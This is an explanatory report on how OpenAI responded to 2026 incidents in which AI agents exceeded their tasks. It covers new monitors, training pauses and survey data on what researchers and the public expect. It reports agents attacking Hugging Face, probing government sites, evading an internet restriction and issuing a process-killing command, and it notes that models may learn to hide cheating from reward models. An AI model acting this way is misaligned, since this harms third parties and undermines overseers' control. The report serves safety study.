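OpenAI paused the use of its long-running model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage only because it happened to time out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks.

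After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and on 25 July stopped all training that involved it or models derived from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company has since tightened the isolation of its test environments. It has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, previously concentrated on coding agents used by its own staff, to the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

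OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but delaying a test usually does far less harm than a break-in.

OpenAI is also changing its training by making wider use of reward models that penalise cheating and unsafe behaviour. This might remove the motive for such behaviour, or it might teach a model to avoid only the forms of cheating that the reward model recognises, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to get wrong answers past human raters.

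These measures didn't end the problem. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI couldn't have discovered this by testing capability alone. The agents in all three earlier cases were highly capable, and the problem was what they used their capabilities for.

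### What researchers and the public expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. The survey received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts published a new edition in September 2026, so the older answers are now mainly of interest as a record of what researchers expected before agents like the ones in these incidents existed.

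About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely or very likely that they would frequently surprise humans. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand.

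Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals is a good description of what the agents did in July 2026, 17 years before the date in the question. But the wording covers welcome surprises as well as harmful ones. A strong chess program also finds unexpected ways to achieve its goal, and a researcher who expected only that kind of surprise would have given the same answer as one who expected break-ins. A researcher could also agree with the statement without believing that AI systems will have strange final goals.

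The low response rate adds some uncertainty. If 82% of the 15% who responded agreed, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from

0.15 × 0.82 ≈ 12%

to 97%, depending on what the others thought. Such extremes are very unlikely. If the people who didn't respond were 20 percentage points less inclined to agree, the overall figure would be 65%, still a clear majority. A more basic problem is that researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so 2,778 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 2,778 independent observations would be.

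Pollsters usually ask the public how they feel about AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The question didn't cover the reasons for their concern. People worried about losing their jobs and people worried about agents ignoring instructions would have chosen the same answer, though human supervision of AI might reassure only the second group.

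Opinion of this kind is still relevant to policy. When an agent acts outside its task, its developers aren't the only people who bear the risk, as Hugging Face and the maintainer of the open-source project found out. Polls can help determine how much of that risk is acceptable, since the answer depends partly on what people will tolerate. Finding out how likely an agent is to exceed its instructions requires testing the agent.
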